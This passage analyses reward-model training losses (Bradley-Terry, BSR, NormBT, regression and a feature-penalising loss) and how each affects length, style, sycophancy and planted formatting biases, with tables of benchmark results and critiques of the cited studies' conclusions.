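A batch is the group of pairs that the model processes in one training step, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the penalty squares the batch's average score, it has the same slope for every score in the batch, and scores of +10 and −10 cancel out. This contradicts Hong and colleagues' statement that the penalty pulls hardest on the most extreme scores. Over many random batches, the penalty is smallest when the scores of the two answers to each prompt average zero. It therefore determines the constant for each prompt that the Bradley-Terry loss leaves undetermined, but it doesn't act directly on the gap between the two scores.

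To test whether reward models generalise, Hong and colleagues trained six base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with four seeds each, on 51,200 pairs labelled by ArmoRM, an existing reward model. With the ordinary loss, one measure of agreement with ArmoRM's rankings was 0.705 on new prompts, but fell to 0.587 when the answers also came from language models that had written none of the training answers. BSR helped only slightly with the smallest base models. In that harder test, agreement rose from 0.507 to 0.521 for Llama 3.2 1B and stayed at 0.557 for Qwen2.5 1.5B. They report larger gains for bigger models. A harsher alternative, which divides the gap between the two scores by their overall size, did worse than the ordinary loss in every test.

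BSR had a clearer effect on style bias. The next table shows RM-Bench accuracy for reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B and trained on the Skywork pairs.

| Strength of the penalty (λ) | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy minus Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.4% | 74.0% | 47.8% | 40.6 points | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 87.4% | 74.3% | 47.9% | 39.5 points | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 85.0% | 73.5% | 52.1% | 32.9 points | 70.2% |
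| 0.01 | 81.9% | 72.5% | 55.7% | 26.2 points | 70.0% |

The strongest penalty narrowed the gap between Easy and Hard by 35%, but overall accuracy hardly changed. A developer who looked only at the overall figure would conclude that the new loss had no effect. Accuracy on Normal fell by 1.5 points, so the penalty reduced a bias without making the model better at judging correctness.

The top row is a reward model that Skywork released, and its training may have differed in other ways. Those differences probably don't explain the gap, since Hong and colleagues' own model with the weakest penalty gave almost the same results, and the gap shrank steadily as they increased λ. Llama's style bias can therefore shrink substantially even when the pairs and labels stay the same. In the patterning experiment, weights computed on Gemma closed only 12% of this gap in a Llama 3.1 8B reward model.

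It is less clear why a penalty on average scores should reduce a preference for elaborate answers. That preference is a difference in scores between answers to the same prompt, which the penalty can affect only indirectly, through the network's shared weights.

The gaps did change, and this affected a chatbot trained on the rewards. Hong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B separately with the ordinary reward model and with the one that had λ at 0.001. The reinforcement learning method compared two answers to each prompt, so any constant added to all of a prompt's rewards cancelled out. Answers averaged 2,180 in length after training with the ordinary reward model and 1,337 with the other. In a comparison that corrects for length, the shorter answers won slightly more often, 9.0% of the time against 8.4%.

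### Ratings instead of choices

A bigger change is to replace the comparison with regression, in which the reward model predicts the numerical ratings people gave each answer and training minimises the squared error.

When Ahrabian and colleagues trained 40 base models with each loss on the HelpSteer2 answers, regression gave higher RewardBench accuracy for 37 of them, and its average advantage across all 40 was 13 points. They report that the HelpSteer2-Preference study had found the two losses about equal with models of around 70 billion parameters.

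Ahrabian and colleagues try to reconcile these results by suggesting that the difference shrinks as base models get stronger, citing Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Their own figures give this little support. Regression's advantage was 10 points with Qwen2.5 7B and an above-average 16 with Gemma 2 9B. It was only 5 points across the nine models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, compared with 15 across the rest. The largest advantage, 28 points, was with Falcon3 10B, the biggest model in the pool.

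A more likely explanation is that the Bradley-Terry training went badly. Ahrabian and colleagues report that it was unstable and prone to overfitting on this small dataset. Their Bradley-Terry model built on Llama 3.2 3B scored 57%. Xie and colleagues got about 75% and 80% from the same base model, using the ordinary loss and 80,000 pairs from other sources. The Bradley-Terry model built on Falcon3 7B scored 51% on RewardBench's Chat category, about the same as guessing, while most regression models scored over 90%.

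The regression models also had more information. They learned from ratings of each answer on several qualities, such as correctness, coherence and verbosity, while the Bradley-Terry models learned only which answer was preferred. Ahrabian and colleagues then combined the predicted ratings into one score, using the weights that gave the best accuracy on a validation set of choices. Their search allowed negative weights, presumably so that verbosity could lower an answer's score. If these regression models had less length bias, the cause might be the verbosity ratings rather than the squared error.

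The pairs that people couldn't separate may matter too. Only the regression data included them, and such ties reduce the weight on irrelevant features.

A fairer test would derive the choices from the ratings, for example by treating the answer with the higher average rating as the winner, and then train both kinds of model on the same answers for the same number of passes. Sun, Shen and Ton came closer to this when they compared Bradley-Terry with classification, because they used the same simulated labels for both losses. They found neither better in general.

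### Would another loss fix the ten pairs?

In the ten-pair example, the longer answer won seven times and length was all the model could detect. Least squares can be applied here by asking for the chosen answer to lead by exactly 1. If w is again the longer answer's lead, the loss is

7 × (w − 1)² + 3 × (w + 1)²

The loss is lowest when 7(w − 1) + 3(w + 1) = 0, which gives w = 0.4. The longer answer still scores higher in all ten pairs.

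| Loss | Longer answer's lead |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 0.85 |
| Classification, which predicts whether each answer won | 1.69 |
| Least squares, with a target lead of 1 | 0.40 |
| Hinge, which stops pushing once the lead reaches 1 | 1.00 |

The sizes of w aren't comparable across losses, since a target lead of 2 would double the least-squares figure, but the sign is always the same. When w is zero, the seven pairs push it up and the three push it down, each with equal force, so training with any loss that treats all pairs alike will start by raising w, which favours length. If the loss is also convex (it has no separate dips to get stuck in), w will be positive at the minimum.

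NormBT would change nothing here, because the distance between the two answers is the same in every pair. A model could satisfy BSR by giving the longer answer +0.425 and the shorter one −0.425, which would still put the longer answer 0.85 ahead. These losses can reduce a length bias only when the model can detect something else, such as correctness, and the new loss gives it more weight. To remove the bias from the ten pairs, the loss would have to include the information that length shouldn't count.

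### Telling the loss what to ignore

Li and colleagues supply that information through their loss, which penalises hidden states that reveal an unwanted feature, such as which of the two answers is longer.

In reward models trained from Llama 3.1 8B on the Skywork pairs, changing only the loss reduced the correlation between answer length and score on RM-Bench from 0.533 to 0.468. Most of the correlation remained, though some of it may be legitimate, since longer answers can be better.

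The ordinary model's correlation with length is surprising, because the chosen texts in the training data averaged 623 tokens and the rejected ones 707. Li and colleagues conclude that the Bradley-Terry objective itself tends to produce a preference for longer answers. The averages don't establish this, because the longer answer could still have won most pairs if the length gaps were much larger in the pairs it lost. The preference could also have come from Llama, which every model in the comparison shared, or from formatting that tends to accompany length.

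Their sycophancy experiment is more informative because it varies the data as well as the loss. They added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to one answer in 20%, 40% or 80% of the pairs in HelpSteer3, another preference dataset. They put the phrase on the chosen answer in 30%, 50% or 70% of those pairs. On each of the nine resulting datasets, they trained a reward model with each of three losses: the ordinary one, their own, and InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the hidden states without targeting any particular feature.

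They then tested each model on ordinary pairs and on pairs with the phrase added to the rejected answer. These are the accuracies when 80% of the training pairs contained the phrase:

| How often the phrase was on the chosen answer | Test | Bradley-Terry | InfoRM | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Ordinary | 82.3% | 89.5% | 88.0% |
| 30% | Phrase on rejected answer | 90.7% | 91.9% | 92.2% |
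| 50% | Ordinary | 86.3% | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| 50% | Phrase on rejected answer | 85.3% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| 70% | Ordinary | 86.4% | 86.4% | 87.2% |
| 70% | Phrase on rejected answer | 79.7% | 84.0% | 86.2% |

Going from 30% to 70% lowered accuracy on the altered pairs by 11.0 points with the ordinary loss, 7.9 with InfoRM and 6.0 with the new loss. When only 20% of the pairs contained the phrase, the drops were 7.9, 4.6 and 8.5 points. The first set of drops suggests an interaction, in which the loss determines how much the planted bias matters, but the new loss had the smallest drop in that set and the largest in the second. With one figure for each combination, we can't tell how much of this is variation between seeds.

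A model can be accurate on the altered pairs because it is robust, which is how Li and colleagues interpret high accuracy, or because it treats the phrase as a sign of a bad answer. When the phrase was mostly on rejected answers, all three models were more accurate on the altered pairs than on the ordinary ones, which suggests they had learned to treat it that way.

A model that ignored the phrase would be equally accurate on both tests. Across all nine datasets, the average difference between the two accuracies was 3.5 points for the ordinary loss, 3.0 for the new one and 1.7 for InfoRM. By this measure, InfoRM was the least affected by the phrase, even though it received no information about it. The new loss did raise accuracy, including on datasets where the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected answers, but higher accuracy doesn't mean that the planted bias was removed.

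### Two cures for one planted bias

The results for formatting are much clearer. Li and colleagues started with 71,600 pairs and added a few in which an answer in bold type beat the same answer in plain text, or a list beat an unformatted version. The bold pairs made up 0.7% of the training data and the list pairs 1.4%.

| Training | Bold version wins | List version wins | Average over four RewardBench categories |
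|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, with the planted pairs | 89.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, without the planted pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 78.4% |
| New loss, with the planted pairs | 51.2% | 52.0% | 88.7% |

About 500 pairs were enough to make bold type win 89% of the time. This is compatible with Xie and colleagues' finding that pairs with similar hidden states move the weights very little. Two answers that differ only in bold type should have similar hidden states, so each pair should have a small effect, but all 500 push the weights in the same direction, and even a tiny lead counts as a win.

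Either repair eliminated the bias, which the researchers had put in the data. A developer who didn't know that and tried only the new loss might conclude that the Bradley-Terry loss had been at fault. Fixing a flaw by changing the loss is therefore weak evidence of where the flaw came from, and fixing it by changing the data is equally weak evidence.

RewardBench accuracy fell after the planted pairs were removed, which is odd because those pairs taught the model only to prefer formatting. Li and colleagues think the removal made the reward model worse at learning preferences in general. Other possible explanations are that the better answers on RewardBench tend to have more formatting, or that accuracy varies this much between training runs.

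### Better scores or smaller flaws?

The evidence that a different loss can raise benchmark accuracy comes from two base models for NormBT and 40 for regression, although the regression result has the problems described above. Neither study measured a specific flaw. The evidence that a different loss can shrink a specific flaw comes only from reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B. It covers the style gap on RM-Bench, the correlation between length and score, and the planted preferences for bold type and lists.

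Accuracy can't replace the missing bias measurements. BSR reduced Llama's style bias while overall accuracy stayed at 70%, and removing the planted formatting pairs eliminated a bias while accuracy fell by 6 points. So style bias could have shrunk, grown or stayed the same when NormBT improved reasoning.

Hong and colleagues have already trained reward models from six base models on the same 51,200 pairs, with the ordinary loss and separately with BSR. Scoring these reward models on the Easy and Hard splits of RM-Bench would show, without further training, whether the change of loss that reduced Llama 3.1 8B's style bias does the same for smaller Llama models and for Qwen.
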